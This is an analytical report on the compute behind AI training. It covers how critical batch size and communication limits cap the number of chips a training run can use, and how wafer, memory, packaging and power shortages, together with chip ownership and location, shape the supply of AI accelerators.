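Raising the batch size from 4 to 16 million tokens cuts the number of steps by 60% but takes 60% more data. Raising it again to 64 million cuts the steps by only another 37.5% and takes two and a half times as much data. If a developer had a fixed amount of text, the larger batch would produce a worse model.

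The derivation assumes plain gradient descent on a smoothly curved loss, but developers don't train language models that way. McCandlish and colleagues still found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude on eight tasks. Useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of images for image recognition to millions of game steps for Dota 2.

The noise scale also rose as the models improved. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) explains that this makes sense because detecting a model's remaining errors takes more text as its predictions get closer to the real distribution of text.

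### Measurements on language models

In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) tested whether the critical batch grows because models get bigger or because they train on more text. They trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted how many updates each needed to reach a target loss at different batch sizes. They defined the critical batch as the largest one that needs at most 20% more data than a small, efficient batch.

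The amount of training text affected the critical batch far more than the model's size did. With the data fixed at about 3 billion tokens, doubling the model's size raised the critical batch by only 6%. Training a 302-million-parameter model on more text raised it about as much as enlarging the model and the data together. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) supports this finding with a different formula, in which the relation between batch size and the number of steps needed depends on the data and barely on the model's size.

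*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives Zhang and colleagues' law for how the critical batch size grows with training data as 22.91 × D^0.47. The law agrees with their formula for model size if D is in millions of training tokens and the result is in sequences of 512 tokens. Doubling the data raises the critical batch size by 39%. For 15 trillion tokens, the law gives about 28 million tokens per update, but this extrapolates to roughly 600 times the data in Zhang and colleagues' largest runs.

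Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the critical batch size changes during training. They took saved copies of OLMo, an open model, from different points in its training and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. At each point, they looked for the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. This size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. The pattern was similar for the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions.

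The gradient noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower than the critical batch size that Merrill and colleagues measured directly, and for the 7-billion-parameter model it didn't follow the same trend. The noise scale is therefore a poor way to choose the batch size for a language model trained with Adam, though McCandlish and colleagues' theory still helps explain why large batches bring diminishing returns.

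Merrill and colleagues' results suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them as training goes on. They tried this on the 1-billion-parameter model, doubling the batch twice and multiplying the learning rate by the square root of two each time. This run took 43% fewer updates than the model's original training run and ended with a slightly lower loss.

### Where the studies disagree

The useful batch size keeps rising with the amount of data in Zhang and colleagues' law, but flattens in Merrill and colleagues' curve. Both results could be right, because Zhang's group measured an average over whole runs, while Merrill's group measured single points within a run. Merrill's group says it is unclear whether their curve would produce the growth in Zhang's law. Neither group trained on anything close to 15 trillion tokens.

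The studies also define the critical batch differently. Zhang and colleagues define it as the batch at which a run needs 20% more than the minimum data, which by McCandlish and colleagues' formulas is a fifth of Bc. Zhang and colleagues' 28 million tokens would therefore be about 140 million by McCandlish and colleagues' definition.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) compared batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens in runs of 10.4 billion tokens, and the best loss varied by no more than 0.004 between batch sizes. Zhang and colleagues' law puts the critical batch for that much data at about 0.9 million tokens, so a batch of 2 million should have done noticeably worse. The runs used a different optimisation method, which may tolerate larger batches.

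Researchers also disagree about small batches. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical batch size from the optimal one, which gives the best final model. Several groups have found that language models train badly with very small batches, which would put the optimal size somewhere in the middle. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), Marek, Lotfi and colleagues argue that bad settings for the Adam optimizer caused at least some of these results.

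With a common setting for Adam's running average of squared gradients, 0.95, the influence of an old gradient halves every 13.5 updates. At 512 sequences per update, that is about 6,900 sequences, but at one sequence per update it is only 13.5, too few for a steady average. Marek and colleagues keep the half-life constant in tokens by using

new setting = old setting^(new batch / old batch)

For a batch of one sequence, the rule changes 0.95 to 0.9999. When they applied it to an earlier experiment in which small batches had done worse, the disadvantage disappeared. In their own tests, batches as small as one sequence matched or beat large ones for the same amount of text and were less sensitive to the learning rate. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained one sequence at a time without optimiser state matched their AdamW baseline, but they lacked the resources to tune that baseline. When they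 did tune AdamW on a 124-million-parameter model, training without optimiser state did slightly worse.

Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware at full speed. On one GPU, that may be a few thousand tokens. Accumulating gradients beyond that point uses memory for the running total and delays each update without saving any arithmetic. They make an exception for runs with several copies of the model, where exchanging gradients is the bottleneck, and acknowledge that a large cluster may need many millions of tokens per update. Their advice conflicts with common practice on a few chips, but much less with how companies train their largest models.

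### From a useful batch to a number of chips

In data parallelism, each chip needs enough tokens per update to hide the exchange of gradients behind its arithmetic. For H100s in servers of eight, the minimum is about 2,500 tokens per GPU. The critical batch size limits how many tokens are worth processing in one update, so

largest number of chips = largest useful batch / minimum tokens per chip

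With 16 million tokens per update, the limit is about 6,400 H100s. Using 16,384 this way would require 41 million tokens per update. If Bc is 16 million, the run would then need 78% more text to reach the same loss than with a 16-million-token batch. It would use 2.56 times as many GPUs but finish only 30% sooner.

The limits for newer systems follow from their network speeds:

| System | Minimum tokens per chip | Chips for 16 million tokens | Combined BF16 peak (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) |
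|---|---|---|---|
| H100, servers of 8 | 2,470 | 6,480 | 6.4 |
| B200, servers of 8 | 5,630 | 2,840 | 6.4 |
| Ironwood, three axes | 3,850 | 4,160 | 9.6 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 2,500 | 6,400 | 14.4 |

The H100 and the B200 have the same combined peak speed because the minimum number of tokens per chip is the chip's speed divided by its network bandwidth. The maximum number of chips is the batch size divided by that minimum, so multiplying it by the speed of each chip gives the batch size times the bandwidth. A faster chip with the same network connection therefore lets a developer reach the same total with fewer chips, but it doesn't increase the total computing power that data parallelism can use efficiently.

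Tensor and pipeline parallelism relax this limit because they divide the arithmetic and the gradients of each copy of the model among many chips. With 50 GB/s of network bandwidth per GPU, each copy needs about 20,000 tokens per update, regardless of how many GPUs it is spread across. That is 2,500 tokens per GPU if the copy is spread across eight GPUs, and about 155 if it is spread across 128.

On this calculation, a batch of 16 million tokens could be split across 800 copies of the model, running on about 100,000 H100s. Meta used only 128 copies for Llama 3, so each copy processed about 125,000 tokens per update, six times the minimum.

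Pipelines usually run short of work before the number of model copies gets near 800. A copy with 20,000 tokens has only two full sequences of 8,192 tokens to send through its pipeline. In a simple pipeline with 16 stages, the chips would then be idle 88% of the time. Even with 16 sequences, about what each Llama 3 copy had, they would be idle 48% of the time.

Engineers can reduce the waiting by interleaving, which gives each stage several separate blocks of layers. Each microbatch then passes through every stage several times, and the first pass reaches the last stage sooner. For p stages, m microbatches and i blocks per stage, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give

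idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + i × m)

With eight blocks per stage, the 48% falls to about 10%, but the stages exchange roughly eight times as much data. Each block must still contain at least one layer.

### What happens on up to 2,048 H100s

In one test in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with sharded data parallelism, giving each Nvidia H100 GPU two sequences of 4,096 tokens. Going from 128 to 2,048 GPUs cut the speed of each GPU by 37%, so 16 times as many GPUs did only 10 times as much work. Power use per GPU fell by just 6%, from 658 to 620 W, because GPUs use nearly as much power when waiting for data as when computing.

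Each GPU had 8,192 tokens, over three times the minimum of about 2,500, yet communication still slowed it down. The minimum accounts only for bandwidth, and this slowdown came from delay. One layer of this model takes up about 0.4 GB, so each of the 2,048 GPUs stores only 0.2 MB of it. To collect the layer, the GPUs pass these small pieces around a long ring, and the delay at each step adds up.

Adding tensor parallelism shortened the rings and raised the speed on 2,048 GPUs by 53%. This brought each GPU back to about 96% of its speed in the 128-GPU run, so most of the 37% loss came from how the engineers had divided the work.

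Adding GPUs while keeping the global batch fixed causes a loss of efficiency that is harder to avoid. Fernandez and colleagues trained with 32 sequences per update, or 131,072 tokens, on 16 to 256 GPUs, using the best division of the work for each number of GPUs. MFU fell from 40% to less than 15%, so 16 times as many GPUs gave at most six times the speed. With 256 GPUs, each averaged 512 tokens per update. The batch was tiny compared with those of large runs, but utilisation also fell by more than 30% in tests of models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on 512 to 2,048 GPUs.

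Faster GPUs can use a smaller share of their peak speed. With the best settings for each chip, model FLOPs utilization (MFU) was 60% on A100s and 41% on H100s. The H100's peak speed is 3.2 times the A100's, but it did only 2.2 times as much useful work per second because its links hadn't improved as much.

Fernandez and colleagues expected larger groups of GPUs with fast links, such as Nvidia's GB200 racks, to help, but didn't test any. The November 2026 MLPerf results offer some evidence, on a much larger model. Nvidia's GB300 system lost no efficiency between 256 and 1,024 GPUs, but with eight times as many, 8,192, it was only 5.2 times as fast. Communication may not cause all of that loss, because larger batches need more text to reach the required quality.

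### Updates have to happen in sequence

Even with unlimited chips, a developer must finish each update before starting the next, because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. Training on 15 trillion tokens at 16 million tokens per update takes 937,500 updates, or 21.7 days at two seconds each. More chips shorten the run only if they shorten each update or make a larger batch worthwhile.

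Longer runs are likely to need more updates even if the useful batch grows. Under Zhang and colleagues' law, ten times as much data raises the critical batch about threefold, so the number of updates rises 3.4-fold. At two seconds per update, the run takes 74 days. If the critical batch stays at 16 million tokens, as the flat part of Merrill and colleagues' curve would suggest, the run takes 217 days.

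Two seconds per update is far above the physical minimum. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that a matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, however small it is. They measured about half of that on an A100 and added the rest for communication between chips. If a model has 100 layers, and each layer requires two multiplications in the forward pass and two steps that must run in sequence in the backward pass, an update takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. At that rate, 937,500 updates would take less than an hour.

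### How large a training run could become

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a theoretical model to find out when these delays and the movement of data would start to matter. Their program searches for the fastest way to divide a run among H100 servers. They assume a three-month run and a dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. For the simplest calculations, they use a batch of 4 million tokens and a model with 100 layers.

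On those assumptions, the largest possible run is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. It would train a model with 440 trillion parameters in 2.2 billion updates, which at 3.6 milliseconds each would take the full three months, and adding chips couldn't make it faster.

Efficiency drops much earlier, at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the chips start waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put this threshold where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. They also tested several improvements:

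| Assumption | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s with ordinary networks | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed everywhere and delays ten times shorter | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Ordinary networks, but much faster growth in batch size | 3 × 10³³ |

The first threshold is about 500 times Llama 3's training compute. A three-month run of that size would need about 6.5 million H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected training runs to reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years if training compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year. They also calculated that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, so funding could limit the size of training runs before bandwidth does.

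The batch size is the most important uncertainty. The limits are proportional to the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so increasing the batch from 4 million to 16 million tokens raises them 16-fold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations let the batch grow as training compute to the power of 1/6. The last row of the table uses a power of about 1/3, based on DeepSeek's experiments, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this optimistic. Zhang and colleagues' law implies a power of 0.235 when data and model size grow together, roughly midway between the two.

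Wider models with fewer layers would also help, because chips can share the work within a layer but must process the layers in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much quality such models would lose. They ignore chip failures, which makes their estimates optimistic, and warn that their simple formulas could be off by a factor of 10 to 100.

Newer hardware can move the threshold in either direction. When bandwidth is the limit, their formulas make the largest efficient run proportional to

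(network bandwidth² × memory bandwidth / arithmetic speed²)²

A server with eight B200s has 2.3 times the arithmetic speed and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of one with eight H100s, but the same network bandwidth of 400 GB/s. That lowers the threshold to about a fifth of the H100 figure, or 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A GB200 rack connects 72 GPUs with fast links and has nine times the outside bandwidth of an eight-GPU server. Treating the whole rack as one unit, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph do with servers, raises the threshold to about 17 times the H100 figure, or roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The threshold therefore depends more on how many GPUs share fast links than on how fast each GPU is.

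### Training across several sites

A company that can't get enough power in one place can spread a run over several data centres. This doesn't enlarge the useful batch, because all the sites contribute to the same update.

Distance is a minor problem for data parallelism, which Google used between data centres to train Gemini 2.5. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre, so two exchanges per update add only 10 milliseconds to a two-second update. Tensor parallelism would be impractical over that distance, because four exchanges in each of 100 layers would add two seconds to every microbatch.

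When two sites train a model with 405 billion parameters, each still has to send the other 810 GB of BF16 gradients per update. Even if the exchange can take the full two seconds, it requires 405 GB/s, or 3.2 terabits per second, in each direction.

Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo, introduced in 2023, exchange data much less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many updates. The sites then combine their changes to the weights, and all continue from the result. If they do this every 500 updates, the average traffic in the example falls from 405 GB/s to 0.8 GB/s, which an ordinary long-distance connection can carry.

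With DiLoCo, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so unlike gradient accumulation, it doesn't reproduce normal training. If each site uses a full 16-million-token batch, the copies will probably learn many of the same things, so two sites won't make twice the progress. Fernandez and colleagues mention DiLoCo as a way to reduce communication but tested only ordinary training. DiLoCo could make Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's bandwidth threshold less important, but their latency limit would still apply within each site, where every update must wait for the previous one.

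## What limits the production of AI chips

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that communication starts to seriously slow a three-month training run at about 6.5 million H100s. Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped 7 million GPUs from its two latest generations by October 2025, a figure Epoch AI uses to check its own sales estimates. A single run on 6.5 million H100s would have required more than half the combined computing power of the GPUs in Nvidia's figure.

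Making more accelerators takes more processors, more memory and more packaging to join the two, and running them takes data centres with enough electricity. The binding constraint is the input that would raise output if there were more of it. Suppose a chipmaker has enough processors for 100 accelerators, enough memory for 80 and enough packaging for 90. It can finish only 80, so memory is the binding constraint. More processors would add nothing, and memory for another 20 accelerators would add only 10, because packaging would then run out.

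### From wafer to data centre

Nvidia and Google design their chips but rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, to make them. TSMC builds the circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers 30 cm across, using machines that project each pattern with light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. By July 2026 TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Chipmaking tools reportedly take as long as eight months to arrive, up from three to six.

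TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced wafers, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a new wafer factory takes years to build and equip. The AI building boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025, according to a March 2026 analysis by SemiAnalysis described in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to fall short of demand for at least another two years.

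Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, and could take nearly four times as much with the newest version, HBM4. New memory factories are also slow to build. SK Hynix is building a $13 billion factory that won't open until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

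TSMC then mounts the processors and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. It calls this process CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) and controls nearly all the capacity for it, though Intel and a few specialist packaging companies offer alternatives. Packaging lines are quicker to build than wafer factories, and TSMC's capacity grew almost fivefold in two years. Finished packages also need testing. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, the H100's generation, and Rubin could take seven times as long, so each machine tests fewer chips.

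AI chip production responds slowly to changes in demand. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC makes a chip's processors about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages the chip about eight weeks before. On that schedule, extra wafers in October can't raise deliveries until the following year.

Many companies assemble servers, but electricity usually comes from a local utility, and a large new connection can take years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a data centre's power use at about twice the rated power of its chips. A million B200s, at 1,000 W each, would therefore need about 2 GW, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

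### How the bottleneck has moved

Wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging have all been in short supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. As TSMC added lines, their share fell to 80–85% and memory became a tighter constraint than packaging, Epoch AI reported in May 2026.

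Epoch AI bases part of this account on the four companies' share of each input. It estimates that in 2025 they used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced wafers. Sold-out order books and high prices are better evidence of a shortage than these high shares. Hardly anyone except AI chip designers buys HBM or CoWoS, so the four would have a large share even in a glut.

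Most advanced wafers in 2025 went into phones, computers and other products. AI companies could therefore get more wafers without waiting for a new factory by outbidding other buyers, which they couldn't do with HBM or CoWoS.

By 2026, AI chip designers also had much less room to get more wafers. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's Ironwood and eighth-generation TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X all use TSMC's 3-nanometre process. SemiAnalysis estimated that AI would take just under 60% of those wafers in 2026, and forecast 86% in 2027. It also expected TSMC to run the process above its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 by moving some manufacturing steps to other factories.

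Packaging capacity has kept growing, although reports differ on how fast. TSMC doesn't publish its capacity, and the figures below for 2026 onwards come from Tom's Hardware, Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* and TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*, which all rely on Taiwanese media or industry estimates.

| Year | CoWoS wafers per month | Status |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | estimate |
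| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | estimate |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | estimate |
| 2026 | 106,000–130,000 | estimate |
| 2027 | 200,000–227,000 | forecast |
| End of 2028 | 260,000 | forecast |

The market researcher TrendForce expected the shortfall in TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity to shrink from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year, according to techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. But in October, TSMC was reportedly considering raising its packaging prices by as much as 20%, which suggests that customers can't easily find capacity elsewhere. TSMC hasn't confirmed the increase.

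Packages are also getting bigger, so the number of chips won't rise in proportion to the number of wafers. Engineers measure packages in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can print in one step (858 mm²). TSMC now makes packages of up to 5.5 reticles and plans to reach 14 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. If every customer moved from 5.5 to 14 reticles, twice as many wafers would yield about a fifth fewer packages, though each would have far more computing power.

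### Will memory stay short until 2030?

SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that long-term contracts already cover more than half the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion. This 80% margin suggests that customers could not easily buy the memory elsewhere.

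Samsung, one of the other two suppliers, has sold all the HBM4 it will make in 2027, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). The company expects the shortage to get worse in 2027 and last into 2028, partly because the next versions of HBM need larger chips with more metal layers. Micron, the third supplier, had committed over 75% of its planned output for fiscal 2027 by the start of October, according to The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*.

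A shortage through 2027 therefore looks very likely, and one through 2028 probable. The case for a shortage lasting until 2030 is much weaker. SK Hynix benefits when customers expect scarcity, because they sign longer contracts at higher prices. Its forecast also depends on AI spending several years from now. Investors have begun to doubt that spending, as SK Hynix's share price shows. In late October it was down just over half from its mid-year peak. Memory makers have also overbuilt after earlier shortages, though a factory that opens in 2030 can't cause a glut before then.

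The contracts also cover less than some reports suggest. CNews reports that SK Hynix has effectively sold out its memory until 2029, which fits Ganglani's "more than half" only if CNews is including looser orders. SK Hynix's forecast covers all memory, not just HBM. Suppliers can make more HBM by making less ordinary memory, as they have been doing, so the shortage could ease for AI chips while continuing for phones and PCs.

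### Is power now the limit?

In May 2026, *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing. A Stanford course website names electricity instead and argues that computing power can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing input. It gives growth rates of 15% a year for energy capacity, 45% for chip production and 310% for demand.

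The weakest-link idea is right, but growth rates alone can't identify the weakest link. An input that grows slowly doesn't limit production while there is a surplus of it, and newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. That record covers only one site at a time, but it is also hard to reconcile with a total supply of computing power that grows by 15% a year.

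There is better evidence that construction is a problem. Ganglani cites continued bottlenecks in building data centres as one reason investors expect AI spending to slow. Data centre spending can also take a long time to produce any computing power. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated the big cloud companies' annual capital spending at around $600 billion and said only some of it pays for computing that comes online the same year.

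Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. The gap of about 4 million comes from Epoch AI's assumption that chips take three months to go into service, so it doesn't show whether chips are sitting unused for lack of power.

A memory shortage limits how many accelerators factories can finish, while a lack of power limits how many their owners can run. If power were holding back the whole industry, buyers would soon cut their orders, and HBM would become easier to get. In October 2026 they were still signing memory contracts years ahead. Memory is therefore the most likely limit on production in late 2026, with 3-nanometre wafers close behind. Power can still be the tighter limit for a particular company or region, and it could become so for the whole industry if memory supply catches up.

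### Why TPUs don't simply add to the supply of GPUs

A customer who can't get GPUs may be able to get TPUs instead, but this doesn't increase the total supply of accelerators, because Google and Nvidia now need the same wafers, the same kind of packaging and HBM from the same three companies. SemiAnalysis calculated that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers now used for smartphone chips could make either about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more Ironwood TPUs.

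Which choice yields more computing power depends on the number format:

| | 700,000 Rubins | 1.5 million Ironwoods |
|---|---|---|
| Combined BF16 peak (10²¹ FLOP/s) | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Combined FP8 peak (10²¹ FLOP/s) | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Combined HBM (million GB) | 202 | 309 |

The Ironwoods would be 24% faster in BF16, but the Rubins would be 77% faster in FP8. The Ironwoods would also need 53% more HBM, which is a disadvantage while memory is the scarcer input.

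A second designer adds supply if it uses the scarce inputs more efficiently or brings in a manufacturer that wasn't making AI chips before. Google may be bringing in Intel this way, by using its packaging process, EMIB-T. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) mentions reports that Intel has won orders for millions of TPUs. Analysts cited by TecnoAndroid forecast that Intel's capacity will equal 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028.

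Google can't move a finished design between TSMC's and Intel's packaging processes, because they aren't compatible. Extra packaging capacity also only helps if there are processors and HBM to package. While memory supply is the limit, Intel's new lines could take work from TSMC's without increasing the total number of accelerators produced.

### How many accelerators there are

No company publishes full sales figures for every chip, so most totals are estimates. The figures from the Taiwanese financial company Fubon date from July 2026, so even its number for 2026 is partly a forecast.

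| Accelerator | Period | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | up to October 2025 | 4 million | Nvidia's disclosure |
| Nvidia Blackwell | up to October 2025 | 3 million | Nvidia's disclosure |
| Google TPUs | third quarter of 2026 | about 800,000 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2026 | 8.2 million | Fubon's estimate |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2028 | 12.4 million | Fubon's forecast |
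| Google TPU v9 | by 2028 | 12–15 million | Fubon's forecast |

To compare chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by the H100's. An Ironwood counts as about 2.3. This measure ignores memory, links between chips and how much of the peak speed a program can reach. In most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals, the upper end is about twice the lower end, so its totals could easily be off by a third or more.

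The 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 were about three times the total a year earlier. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026, so growth may pick up once it does.

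### More chips or faster chips

Computing power can grow when factories make more accelerators or faster ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found in 2025 that both had contributed to the growth of the largest AI systems, whose performance doubled every nine months.

Most of the growth in the computing power of TPUs shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026 came from making more chips rather than faster ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip was about 21% faster (2 / 1.65 ≈ 1.21).

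Speed per chip should matter more when Rubin and Google's eighth-generation TPUs make up a larger share of sales. Peddie (2026), in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI*, reports that Google has gone from releasing a new TPU every two years to releasing two in one year. A faster chip helps most when it needs no more of the scarce inputs. For each gigabyte of HBM, Rubin can do about 2.4 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as the B200, but only about 11% more BF16 arithmetic.

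### Do the forecasts for 2028 fit?

Fubon's forecasts imply modest growth in the number of Nvidia's chips, from 8.2 million in 2026 to 12.4 million in 2028, or 23% a year. The number of Google's TPUs would have to grow much faster to reach 12–15 million in 2028. At the third quarter's rate, Broadcom would ship about 3.2 million TPUs in a year, so this would be roughly a fourfold to fivefold increase.

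The two companies' combined shipments would then grow by about 50% a year. For the computing power added each year to keep growing 2.5-fold, the average chip would have to get about 1.7 times as fast every year. That is possible in FP8, where the speed of Nvidia's chips nearly doubled each year between the B200 and Rubin, but in BF16 it rose by only a third a year.

These numbers look optimistic given the limits on packaging. If every chip used a package of 9.5 reticles, a size TSMC plans to offer in 2027, only about five of the square packages would fit on a round wafer. Nvidia's 12.4 million GPUs and Google's 12–15 million TPUs would then need more than 400,000 CoWoS wafers a month. Even with eight packages per wafer, the most that area alone would allow, they would need 254,000–285,000 a month, about as many as TSMC reportedly plans to process by the end of 2028. Intel's forecast capacity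 wouldn't close the gap between TSMC's plans and the 400,000 wafers needed.

The TPU v9 will have four processor dies, but its package size isn't public, and smaller packages would ease the problem. "By 2028" may also mean a total over more than one year. Still, the calculation supports Fubon's doubt that TSMC alone could meet Google's demand. TechSpot labels the forecast a rumour, and 15 million is the top of an analyst's range, not a production target Google has announced.

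## Who controls the chips: companies, countries and export rules

While memory and advanced wafers are scarce, supplying an accelerator to one buyer leaves one fewer for the others. Nvidia designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing power, and five American companies own most of that power. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent nearly all the computing power they use. Almost three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

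### Four kinds of concentration

Epoch AI has the best estimates of who owns AI chips (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026), who uses them (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026) and where they are (*Geopolitics of AI*). It counts chips in H100-equivalents, based on their peak 8-bit speed. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives the split by designer in the same units.

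| Concentration in | Largest shares | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia 65.5%, Google 22% | shipments, fourth quarter of 2025 | estimated shipments × peak speed |
| Ownership | five US companies 71%, including Google at about 25% | total at end of 2025 | company disclosures and analysts' estimates of who bought the chips |
| Use, including rental | five AI developers, about 38% of operating chips | December 2025 | power capacity, financial filings, data-centre analysis |
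| Location | US 72%, China about 10% | since 2022 | customs records and domestic production |

Nvidia's share of the AI chip market is lower than the 90% or more sometimes reported if the count includes chips that cloud companies design for themselves. The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous website, treats those chips as a separate market and puts Nvidia's share at 80–92%. According to Voronoi, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2025, and AMD, its main rival in GPUs, shipped 226,000. Nvidia's share is 93% of those two companies' shipments, but 65.5% when Google, Amazon and Huawei are included. The higher figure is a better guide for a company that wants to buy chips and run them in its own building, because it couldn't buy Google's until 2026.

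Google has kept pace with Nvidia since then but hasn't clearly gained on it. TPU shipments were 33% of Nvidia's in that quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, they were 2 million H100-equivalents. That is about 35% of Nvidia's quarterly average if Nvidia ships the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects for the year.

Epoch AI estimates that the combined share of the five big owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate a share of about 80% for a broader group of American cloud companies. Differences of a few percentage points mean little, because a double count had inflated Epoch AI's world total by about 5% until Epoch AI removed it in April 2026.

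At the end of 2025 Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used only about 1.6 million. The rest ran Google's search, advertising and other products, or went to cloud customers. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates have wide ranges (1 to 2.5 million for DeepMind), so OpenAI's lead is uncertain.

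Nobody has published a measured breakdown of the rental market. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes Amazon, Microsoft and Google as "almost certainly" the three largest AI clouds, but doesn't give their market shares.

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5% to 15%, depending on whether they include smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, just over 5% of the world total. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips adds 660,000, which brings the share to about 9%, close to the 10% estimated from customs records. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and estimates 2.8 million, or 14%.

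China's official figures are roughly consistent with this. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a national total of 788 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic in June 2025 and a forecast of 1,037 × 10¹⁸ for the end of the year. The forecast is equivalent to about 1.05 million H100s. Outside counts may still miss a good deal of computing power. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because little about them is public.

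### How buyers secure scarce chips

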